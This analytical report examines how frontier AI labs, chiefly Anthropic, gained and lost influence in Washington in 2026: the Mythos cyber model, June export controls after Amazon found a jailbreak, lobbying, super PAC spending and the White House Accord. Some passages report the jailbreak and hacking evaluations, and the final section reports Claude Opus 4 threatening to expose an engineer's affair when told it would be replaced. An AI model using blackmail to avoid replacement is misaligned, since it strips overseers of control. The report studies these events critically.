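On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026), saying the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic decided against a general release. It gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

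Anthropic made it possible to check some of its claims later. For many flaws that nobody had yet fixed, it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of a description it kept secret. Once the company releases the description, anyone can check it against the hash. A match proves that Anthropic had the details in April, but not that the flaw was serious or that the model found it without human help.

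The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell gathered the heads of large banks at the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models. The chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that people familiar with the meeting thought Powell's presence showed that the concern was financial stability and was unrelated to the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Canada's finance ministry and central bank discussed the model with bank executives that Friday.

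This was agenda-setting, and it gave Anthropic's warning a more authoritative messenger. In the experiment by Camp and colleagues, a legislature's own staffer persuaded members, while an outside advocate with the same information did not. Bankers likewise heard about Mythos from their own regulators, who had no model to sell. But the claim came from Anthropic, and the public record does not show how far the regulators had checked it. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* objects that the meeting left no written record, so the banks could not verify the grounds for the warning. It adds that a bank's directors might still face lawsuits for ignoring the warning, a question no court has decided. The most senior financial regulators took up Anthropic's concern, though the meeting produced no rules.

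### Talks on government access

Civilian agencies soon wanted to use Mythos too. The Treasury hoped to look for vulnerabilities with it, and on 14 April the White House budget office told agencies that it was setting up protections that might allow them to use the model. On 17 April Amodei met Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive".

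Dependence also gave Anthropic influence among agencies that did not yet have its product. An administration official told Axios that every agency except the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic. An energy department worried about Chinese attacks on the power grid has little reason to care about contract terms for autonomous weapons. A second official accused the company of "fear tactics" and said it was successfully using Mythos to win sympathetic listeners inside government. This is unusually direct evidence of a release's effect on government, and it comes from a critic of Anthropic, though the official was anonymous and may have wanted to discredit the company's warnings.

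By late April the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the supply chain label, which one source described as a way to "save face and bring em back in". The National Security Agency was already using Mythos. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, told Axios (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*) that such exceptions are to be expected when one agency's contract dispute becomes policy for the whole government. Other agencies, she said, do not want to be bound by a negotiation they had no part in.

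Anthropic had gained meetings with the president's closest aides and better relations with civilian agencies, but it had not persuaded the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran the company, and in June he rejected its petition to change the designation, according to Fortune (2026).

The talks also gave officials a say in who could use the model. Anthropic submitted a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials it had added about 50 more. Citing the Washington Post, Herrera and Nolan write that the longer list damaged national security officials' trust, and that it included a South Korean telecommunications firm the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the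 government asked. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 new organisations. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before the next model came out.

### From one model to a general policy

The Trump administration had wanted to leave AI companies largely alone, but by early May it was considering rules on how labs release new models after safety testing. Research organisations took up the subject too. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), urged policymakers to treat Mythos and the models that would follow it as a national security risk requiring urgent action.

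On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that set up a framework for "voluntary" federal oversight. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The main change was to how long the government could examine a model before its developer gave it to other trusted partners. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the draft allowed up to 90 days and the signed order up to 30, while some industry officials had wanted 14.

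Anthropic says that by the end of June it had worked closely with the government for about ten weeks on the approach behind the order. The timing makes it likely that Mythos helped put pre-release testing on the agenda. Anthropic's effect on the order's wording is harder to establish, because the White House consulted many firms and nobody has publicly explained why 90 days became 30.

### The June restrictions

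On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its next model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the Fable release several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

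Within two days, researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Bessent directly. Axios reported instead that Amazon called officials to share its report, and that at least five other companies called as well.

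The next day officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, then gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Soon after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls by letter. Anthropic needed government approval to offer either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. It could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models off for everyone. The US government had never explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

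Anthropic's exclusive knowledge helped it little that day. The company told officials that the jailbreak was narrow and that other models could do the same things, but the officials did not accept this. The theory of credibility suggests one reason. Any company would defend its own product, whereas Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so its warning looked like a statement against interest. Amazon also develops AI models, which made its motives less clear, but officials now had a second informed source and no longer had to rely on Anthropic.

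The available evidence supports Anthropic on the technical point. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and said the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Amazon also got Fable to write code exploiting one flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. A source familiar with the government's thinking objected less to the jailbreak than to Anthropic's response, which the source called "overly confident".

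Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by 14 June, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. Amodei then took a hands-off role, which reduced friction, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz (2026) for *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Tom Brown, one of Amodei's co-founders, met Lutnick. Albergotti and Smith (2026) reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions on 26 June. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

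In return, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. It also promised the government expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic got its models back and kept some power to set the agenda. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if weaker models can match it. If officials adopt the scale, they would judge the next dispute by criteria that Anthropic helped to write. But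 Anthropic did not get the legal process for blocking unsafe releases that its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called for on 12 June.

### Were the warnings hype?

Some of Anthropic's critics thought it exaggerated the danger to gain influence. In October 2025, months before Mythos, the White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". When Mythos appeared, Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quoted a sceptic who objected that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that nobody outside could evaluate. On 1 July, after the June restrictions, Crilly's *Security expert* (2026) reported one expert's view that the warnings were "pure hype".

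Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called Anthropic's Mythos model "a real technical advance" but thought governments had reacted more strongly than the evidence justified. A researcher with early access to the model said AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle "for months if not years", and that the hard part was checking and fixing them without breaking anything. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), which reported both views in May, added that the response had increased both Anthropic's stature and the perceived threat.

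Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in April. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which the institute estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, doing so in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. However, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes that the network had no active defenders and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result could not show whether it would succeed against a well-defended system.

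Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that by May some outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos. If a rival had already matched Mythos, the alarm over one company's model would have been hard to justify.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in June and combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of it. Epoch gave two reasons why people had thought the two models were equal: some testers had used an early version of Mythos, weaker than the one partners received in April, and several of the tests were too easy to separate the best models. The British institute's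 later results support Epoch's analysis. In the institute's first evaluation, Mythos had failed to complete a second simulated attack, on industrial control systems. The April version completed it in three of ten attempts, and no other model completed it at all.

Most of the tests in Epoch's index measure how well a model exploits a known flaw. The evidence on finding new flaws was weaker. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were also searching harder, helped by Anthropic's credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos reported one minor vulnerability and four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that had already been scanned with other AI tools.

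Anthropic was right that the model was much better at turning flaws into attacks, but its claim of a leap in finding flaws remains unproven. Epoch concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype. The practitioners still had a point, because a model can be a real advance without making attacks much more common in the following month.

None of these tests reveals Anthropic's motives. A company can benefit from a true warning, and Anthropic was heading for a stock market listing. But policymakers had less need to guess at its motives once the institute and Epoch had published their findings. Those findings came after the Treasury meeting in April, when Anthropic's own claims had the most influence.

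### Why capability brings control as well as access

Evidence that a model is highly capable can make officials want both to use it and to restrict it. If Mythos can find flaws in the power grid's software, the Department of Energy has a reason to use it and the NSA has a reason to keep it from others. Axios reported that the White House saw Anthropic as "both a risk and a necessity." A lab with an unremarkable model would not get these meetings with officials or face these restrictions.

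Anthropic's own warnings helped set the threshold for control. After the June order, an administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. Anthropic had spent two months telling officials how dangerous such a model could be. When it then had hours to convince them that a gap in one such model's safeguards was minor, officials who had believed its April warning had good reason to doubt it.

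The controls soon affected a competitor. On 26 June OpenAI said it would, at the administration's request, first offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* presented the episode as the state asserting control over AI technology. One person familiar with the matter called the result "a de-facto licensing regime", although Congress had passed no licensing law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, thought the export control letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Even so, Anthropic complied the same evening. It was preparing a stock market listing and could not easily wait for a court to rule while a product was offline.

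One argument for building frontier models is that it gives a safety-minded lab a hearing in government. Mythos did give Anthropic a hearing, but Anthropic also became the first American lab whose models the government blocked.

### Withheld and public releases

A lab that withholds a model signals to policymakers that it thinks the model is dangerous and is willing to give up sales. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, took it this way in April, when he listed Anthropic's agreement to hold back Mythos among the steps keeping the public safe. Such a signal is stronger evidence when the lab gives up more sales.

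Anthropic lost revenue by not releasing Mythos to the general public, but its partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes) and $125 per million output tokens once their credits ran out. It also lost less if it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. The Wall Street Journal reported that the government opposed wider access to Mythos on the grounds that Anthropic lacked this capacity. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint". If that is true, Anthropic gave up more revenue by waiting, which makes its restraint better evidence of sincerity.

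Withholding a model also makes the lab's claims about it harder to check. Anthropic had chosen most of the people who could use Mythos in the first weeks, and many were its business partners. Giving an independent evaluator access helps, because it can publish its findings while the model stays out of attackers' hands. The British institute tested Mythos in this way, and policymakers can learn more from a withheld release with such tests than from one that only the lab describes.

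A public release lets far more people examine the model and the lab's conduct. When Anthropic released Fable 5, researchers objected that the company had obscured when its safeguards were being applied. Anthropic apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff".

A public release also implies that the lab considers its safeguards good enough. Before launching Fable, Anthropic, the US government, the British institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic warned at the launch that narrower ones would probably turn up, but officials still treated a narrow jailbreak as grounds for withdrawing the model.

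Anthropic launched Fable, a safeguarded model of the same class as Mythos, two months after deciding that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. This fit its stated plan, since it had said in its April announcement that it hoped to offer such models widely once it had better safeguards. But the announcement did not specify how strong the safeguards would have to be or who would decide. If Anthropic had agreed on a threshold with an independent evaluator and published it before the launch, both sides could have measured Amazon's jailbreak against it.

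## What do labs gain from lobbying, campaign money and voluntary agreements?

A new frontier model can hold officials' attention for a few months. Bills take longer to pass, so labs also pay lobbyists to follow them from one session of Congress to the next. Labs and their executives also finance election campaigns, and sometimes they respond to demands for regulation by promising to regulate themselves. Signing a voluntary agreement costs almost nothing, whereas Anthropic spent about $3.6 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and had given $40 million to a single campaign group by September.

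### What lobbyists do and what they disclose

A company lobbyist watches for bills and agency rules that could affect the company and tries to change them while they are still drafts. Much of this happens in meetings with aides, where the lobbyist explains how a clause would work in practice, suggests different wording and finds out who else objects. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The topics included export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards.

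The labs lobby on more than safety. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* that the two labs told Congress they had also lobbied on copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement that quarter. A lab that asks for safety rules may therefore be asking the same people for contracts and favourable copyright law, and the disclosures do not show which request it pressed harder.

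The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires companies and lobbying firms to file quarterly reports. The reports list the client, the sum spent, the subjects and bills discussed, and the chambers and agencies contacted, but they don't have to name the legislators or officials or state which side of a bill the company took. People who spend less than a fifth of their working time lobbying for a client generally don't have to register, which exempts most chief executives. Dario Amodei's meeting in April with the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff was more valuable than most lobbyists' meetings, but it would not require him to register.

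Federal reports also leave out state and local politics, where large technology companies spend considerable time and money (Fortune, 2026). This is a serious gap, because California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws and Congress has not.

LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* explains that a company's own lobbying figure is supposed to include what it paid to outside lobbying firms, so adding those firms' reports to the company's counts the same money twice. By LegiList's count, all organisations together reported $5.33 billion of federal lobbying in 2025, 16% more than in 2024, so some of the growth in AI lobbying is part of a general rise.

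The label "AI lobbying" can mislead too, because it covers contractors seeking money for drone ships as well as companies trying to shape the rules for frontier models. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) reports a finding by the consumer group Public Citizen that more than one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI in 2025, overwhelmingly for corporate interests. But Truthout points out that defence contractors increasingly mention AI when they lobby for particular weapons and vehicles, as the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls did with unmanned vessels.

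### How much the companies spend

Journalists and watchdogs group companies differently when they report lobbying spending. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) give figures for individual companies. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, combines the spending of three companies in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. Issue One (2026), a political reform group, covers 11 technology and AI companies and their main trade associations. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* has the widest count, which includes what all clients paid Washington lobbyists for AI-related work.

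| Who spent it | Period | Federal lobbying | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January–March 2026 | $1.6m | Axios |
| OpenAI | January–March 2026 | $1.0m | Axios |
| Meta | January–March 2026 | $7.1m | Axios |
| Anthropic | April–June 2026 | $1.97m | Stan |
| OpenAI | April–June 2026 | $1.2m | Stan |
| Nvidia | April–June 2026 | $1.25m | Stan |
| Meta | April–June 2026 | $5.99m | Stan |
| Meta | July–September 2026 | $5.9m | Gold |
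| OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together | July–September 2026 | about $7.5m | POGO |
| 11 companies and their trade associations | January–June 2026 | $41.8m | Issue One |
| All clients, for work related to AI | 2025 | almost $130m | Bloomberg Government |

POGO and CNBC must be counting spending differently, so these rows do not form one series. POGO reports that its three companies spent 23% more in the third quarter than in the second, which implies about $6.1 million for the second. The CNBC figures in Stan's report total only $4.42 million for the same companies and months. Comparing that total with POGO's $7.5 million for the third quarter would suggest a 70% increase that neither source reports. On POGO's figures, the three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

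Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown fastest among the companies with year-earlier figures. It was $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025, when OpenAI spent $560,000. The company's quarrels with the Trump administration explain only some of the growth. Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* puts Anthropic's spending at $1.18 million in the third quarter of 2025. About half of the increase between early 2025 and mid-2026 had therefore happened before the White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of fear-mongering in October 2025, and before its break with the Pentagon.

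Meta still spends nearly twice as much as Anthropic and OpenAI together, though it also has social networks to defend. It is harder to establish what any of these companies' money achieves than how much they spend. Companies lobby hardest when they feel threatened, and by October members of the current Congress had introduced at least 99 bills on AI, about half of them aimed at reducing harms, according to a tally that POGO cites. A company facing a hostile bill may spend heavily and lose, while one facing no opposition may spend little and get what it wants. Comparing budgets with outcomes could therefore make lobbying look useless even where it works.

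The absence of a federal frontier AI law is also poor evidence of lobbying's effect, because most bills fail in Congress regardless of who lobbies on them. The absence suits companies that want no law and frustrates those that asked for one.

### What research organisations and advocacy groups can spend

Most American research organisations, including METR and AEI, are charities, and tax law restricts how much charities may lobby. A charity can choose to accept a spending limit based on its budget. One that spends $2 million a year may spend up to $250,000 of it on lobbying, and no charity under this rule may spend more than $1 million a year on lobbying. Anthropic spent nearly twice that maximum on lobbying between April and June.

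The same rules make research organisations look less active than they are. Nonpartisan analysis does not count as lobbying, even if it reaches a conclusion about a bill, as long as it sets out the facts fully and fairly and does not urge readers to contact legislators. A think tank can therefore brief congressional aides all year without reporting any lobbying. Advocacy groups can avoid the limit on lobbying by charities if they give up charitable status and, with it, their donors' tax deductions. The disclosures are a fair guide to what companies spend on persuasion in Washington, but a poor basis for comparing companies with research organisations.

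Lobbying is weighted against AI regulation, but some companies favour more oversight, and one of them spent heavily to support it in the 2026 elections. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore overstated the imbalance when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability."

### Two sides with super PACs

American companies cannot give money directly to candidates for Congress, but they can give any amount to a super PAC, a committee that spends on elections without coordinating with the candidates it helps. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) traces this kind of spending to the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*. Super PACs must name their donors, while "dark money" groups can pay for political messages without naming theirs.

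Leading the Future is the main super PAC on the industry's side. Its backers include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First Action, on the other side, supports candidates who want AI regulated. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the group $40 million in two donations, the second of $20 million in late July. In 2025, Meta pledged "tens of millions of dollars" to its own committees, Meta California and the American Technology Excellence Project, Issue One reported.

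By late September, AI companies, investors and executives had given over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups for the midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center. That total covers both sides. If it includes Anthropic's $40 million, other donors gave about $140 million, 3.5 times as much as Anthropic. Michael Beckel of Issue One had already told Fortune in April that the figure was almost $200 million, so the two organisations evidently differ on which donors count as part of the industry.

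Campaign Legal Center, which advocates tighter rules on political money, says AI donors are following the example of the cryptocurrency industry, which has spent heavily on elections and lobbying for several years to avoid strict oversight. It also argues that the AI industry's gifts to Donald Trump's inauguration brought "returns" in influence over policy. The order of events fits that claim, but Trump might have favoured the industry anyway, and donors who expect a president to be friendly have good reason to give early.

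### The Bores race and the November results

The two sides clashed most sharply in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had sponsored New York's frontier AI law. Earle reports that groups linked to Anthropic spent $10 million supporting Bores, including $3 million that Public First Action gave to a PAC backing him. Bores lost to another assemblyman, Micah Lasher.

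Bores lost despite ten million dollars in support. Lasher did not necessarily win because of Leading the Future's money, since he was a serious candidate and might have won if neither side had spent anything. Public First Action held back most of its funds that summer. One of its few other recorded expenses was about $100,000 for an advertisement praising Nikki Budzinski, an Illinois congresswoman who favours government oversight of AI.

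In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. It also judged that AI had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. If so, the pro-safety groups did well more because of which candidates they backed than because of what they told voters about AI, since any group that backs mostly Democrats will do well in a year when Democrats win widely.

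### What election results can prove about money

A group's win rate is a poor measure of its influence, because the group chooses which candidates to back. A group that backs 20 candidates who each already have a 90% chance of winning can expect 18 victories, even if its money changes nothing. A group whose money raises 20 candidates' chances from 50% to 55% each can expect only 11 victories, but that is one more than it could expect if its money had no effect.

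Nobody could detect that difference from the results, because luck alone often moves the total in 20 evenly matched races by two or three seats, and the money adds only one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point change in the chance of winning, a researcher would need more than 1,500 evenly matched races with the money and as many without it, but the House has only 435 seats, and few of them are close.

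Some of what donors gain would not appear in election results. Candidates who saw what Leading the Future spent against Bores may decide not to sponsor AI bills, even in districts where the super PAC never buys an advertisement. That threat is presumably weaker now that the industry's groups have done badly in November's elections. Donors may also get better meetings, as Kalla and Broockman's experiment suggests, although it involved individual donors and nobody has repeated it with AI companies. Stronger evidence of influence would come from checking whether legislators treated AI bills differently after the money arrived, and whether similar legislators whom neither side helped or attacked changed in the same way. The new Congress will provide the first chance to do this on a large scale.

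### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement on AI safety. Trump ordered the government that day to call AI "Super Intelligence". The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", which include outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

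The accord followed a run of AI safety failures. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Pressure for binding rules was high, and the companies stood to gain because the White House responded by endorsing self-regulation. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations", so it does not rule out a statute. Sacks treated the matter as settled and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

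Whether the accord shows the companies' influence depends partly on who wrote it. Basu writes that Trump "extracted" it from them but does not say who drafted it. Its brevity is a sign of their influence if they supplied the text, but if White House staff did, it may just reflect the views of a president who had vowed that morning not to "stifle" AI.

The six signatories do not include Microsoft or Amazon, which also build AI models, or any foreign developer, such as France's Mistral or China's DeepSeek. No evaluators signed either, which is odder because the accord relies on them. No outside body has agreed to test anything, and a company that picks and pays its own evaluator could meet the accord's wording without learning much.

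Trump called the accord "morally binding", effectively admitting that it creates no legal duty. A lab that advertised its compliance while ignoring the accord would still take some legal risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. The government also has informal means of punishment, such as the export controls it imposed on Anthropic's models in June. A signatory might fear the same treatment, but only if officials wanted to punish it and could tell that it had broken its promise. That is difficult to tell because the promise is so short that it fits on one page.

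Signing the accord is also a weak signal of sincerity, because it required so little sacrifice that companies that disagree bitterly about regulation all did it. The accord may be most useful to outsiders as a basis for questions. Legislators and journalists can now ask each of the six companies which outside evaluator it uses, what that evaluator may publish and which board members are independent of management.

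### Measuring industry interference

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms, in five categories, by which companies influence AI regulation. Seven experts compiled the list by meeting weekly for ten months to discuss news reports and earlier work on capture, including studies of the tobacco, oil and drug industries.

| Category | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
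|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political donations, economic threats to a government |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Officials who take jobs in the industry or own a stake in it |
| Market influence | 4 | Setting standards in closed consortia, enlisting small firms to oppose a rule |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Ignoring or misreading existing laws, retaliating against whistleblowers |
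| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Paying for research, exaggerating what AI can do, playing down its risks |

They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. Twenty-five were chosen at random from a pool the experts had collected, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around three international AI summits, in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles had none. The most common were companies' efforts to shape the public debate and their disregard or misreading of existing laws. In 49 articles somebody also offered a justification, most commonly that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or is mere red tape (15).

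Lobbying appears in 40% of the articles from the experts' pool, but in only 3% of the Reuters reports (about two out of 75). Reuters covers lawsuits and fines because courts and regulators announce them, while few people outside a lobbying meeting hear about it, so the counts reflect what becomes news. The experts Wei interviewed, who had watched the industry more closely, ranked direct advocacy second among its channels of influence.

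Classifying the articles also took a lot of judgement. Two team members read each one separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences in discussion. Birhane and colleagues report this openly and acknowledge that their study is descriptive and cannot link any mechanism to a regulatory outcome. Yet they conclude that policymakers should treat capture as an emergency, which is a stronger conclusion than their method supports. Their taxonomy is also looser than Wei and colleagues' definition of capture, since a lobbying meeting can count as a mechanism regardless of what the company asked for or whether it got it.

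### Do companies that ask for regulation want something different?

One objection to such studies is that AI companies don't all want the same policies. Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future spent tens of millions of dollars against each other, and executives at several labs have publicly asked for regulation. The taxonomy has no obvious place for a company that lobbies for stricter rules. Such a company might be classed under lobbying or "ethics washing", which Birhane and colleagues define as posing as a guardian of safety without meaningful action. The second label is accurate only if the company's action is meaningless, so anyone applying it has to examine what the company wants.

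The best systematic evidence on what companies want comes from Europe. Between February and June 2020, before proposing the AI Act, the European Commission asked the public how strict AI rules should be. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) analysed 505 responses from organisations, about 40% of them companies or business associations. Respondents had rated from 1 to 5 the importance of six mandatory requirements, which covered training data, record-keeping, information about a system's purpose, accuracy, human oversight and liability.

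| Type of organisation | Concern about AI | Support for strict rules |
|---|---|---|
| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic and research institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, such as trade unions | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses supported the general aim shared by every kind of organisation, averaging well above the middle of the scale, but wanted laxer rules than any other group. This gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. Technology companies were somewhat less worried about AI than other businesses, though the difference could be due to chance. Their support for strict rules (4.06) did not differ significantly from that of other businesses (4.22).

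We learn little about a company from its public support for regulation, because nearly all respondents supported it. Organisations differ more in how strict a rule they will accept and who they think should check compliance. In written comments, for example, business groups warned of the costs of strict liability, while one non-governmental organisation insisted that a trusted outside body should judge compliance.

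These answers also commit the companies to nothing. A company could rate "human oversight" a 5 in public and work against the detailed rules in private. Tallberg and colleagues cite a press report that OpenAI lobbied to weaken the AI Act while Sam Altman was calling for regulation. The survey also dates from 2020, before the present dispute and before Anthropic existed. Its category of technology firms covers far more than developers of frontier models, so the average cannot rule out that one lab wants much stricter rules than the rest.

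Campaign donations are better evidence of disagreement, because they cost a company money. A company that secretly wanted no regulation is unlikely to give $40 million to elect people who promise it. But the donation could also be a commercial investment. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat who has helped negotiate cybersecurity agreements, told Earle that "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". Carney (2026) goes further in an opinion column, *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, arguing that large companies do not need to capture AI regulation because they created it. On that view, a dispute between two labs over how much to regulate AI could end in a rule that suits one of them but fails the public. To tell these motives apart, a policymaker has to read the particular rule a company supports and work out whom it would burden.

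## Do labs and research organisations bring regulators different evidence?

Officials need facts about the technology to work out whom an AI rule would burden, and many of those facts are known only to the companies they want to regulate. Outsiders can test a model once a lab releases it, but they can't see who uses it and for what, or how the lab's next model behaves. Research organisations offer published studies, legal analysis and comparisons between companies. Much of this evidence reaches regulators through public reports and formal comments on proposed rules, and researchers have counted what the comments cite.

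### What only a lab can see

A lab's servers handle every request its customers make, so the lab can measure how often people ask for help with programming, illness or breaking into computers. Its staff may work with a model for months before the public hears of it. The lab's logs often hold the clearest traces of misuse. Labs also keep secret most of their training methods, including their choice of data, which affect what a model can do and how it fails.

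Chemical regulators have long had a similar problem. *Vinyl Chloride*, a case study of data suppression, reports that manufacturers produce much of the data the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses to assess some of the most widespread and toxic chemicals, and often don't publish it. The EPA had hoped that outside help would save it work, but in 2002 its science adviser, Paul Gilman, said that dealing with the outside parties took staff at least as much time as doing the reviews themselves.

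People disagree about whether officials should discount such data. *Scientific and Legal Perspectives on Science Generated for Regulatory Activities* acknowledges a growing number of studies in which industry-funded research favours its sponsors. It also points out that government-funded scientists may feel pressure to find harm, so a difference between the two groups' results doesn't show which group is wrong. Officials can settle some of these disputes by having someone else repeat the work, but outsiders can't repeat a measurement that depends on a lab's private logs.

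### System cards, usage reports and threat reports

Labs publish some of what they know, including some unflattering test results in their system cards. In May 2025 Anthropic described testing Claude Opus 4 in a fictional scenario where it learned that a company was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In most runs, the model threatened to reveal the affair. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the result showed that the model could behave this way, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

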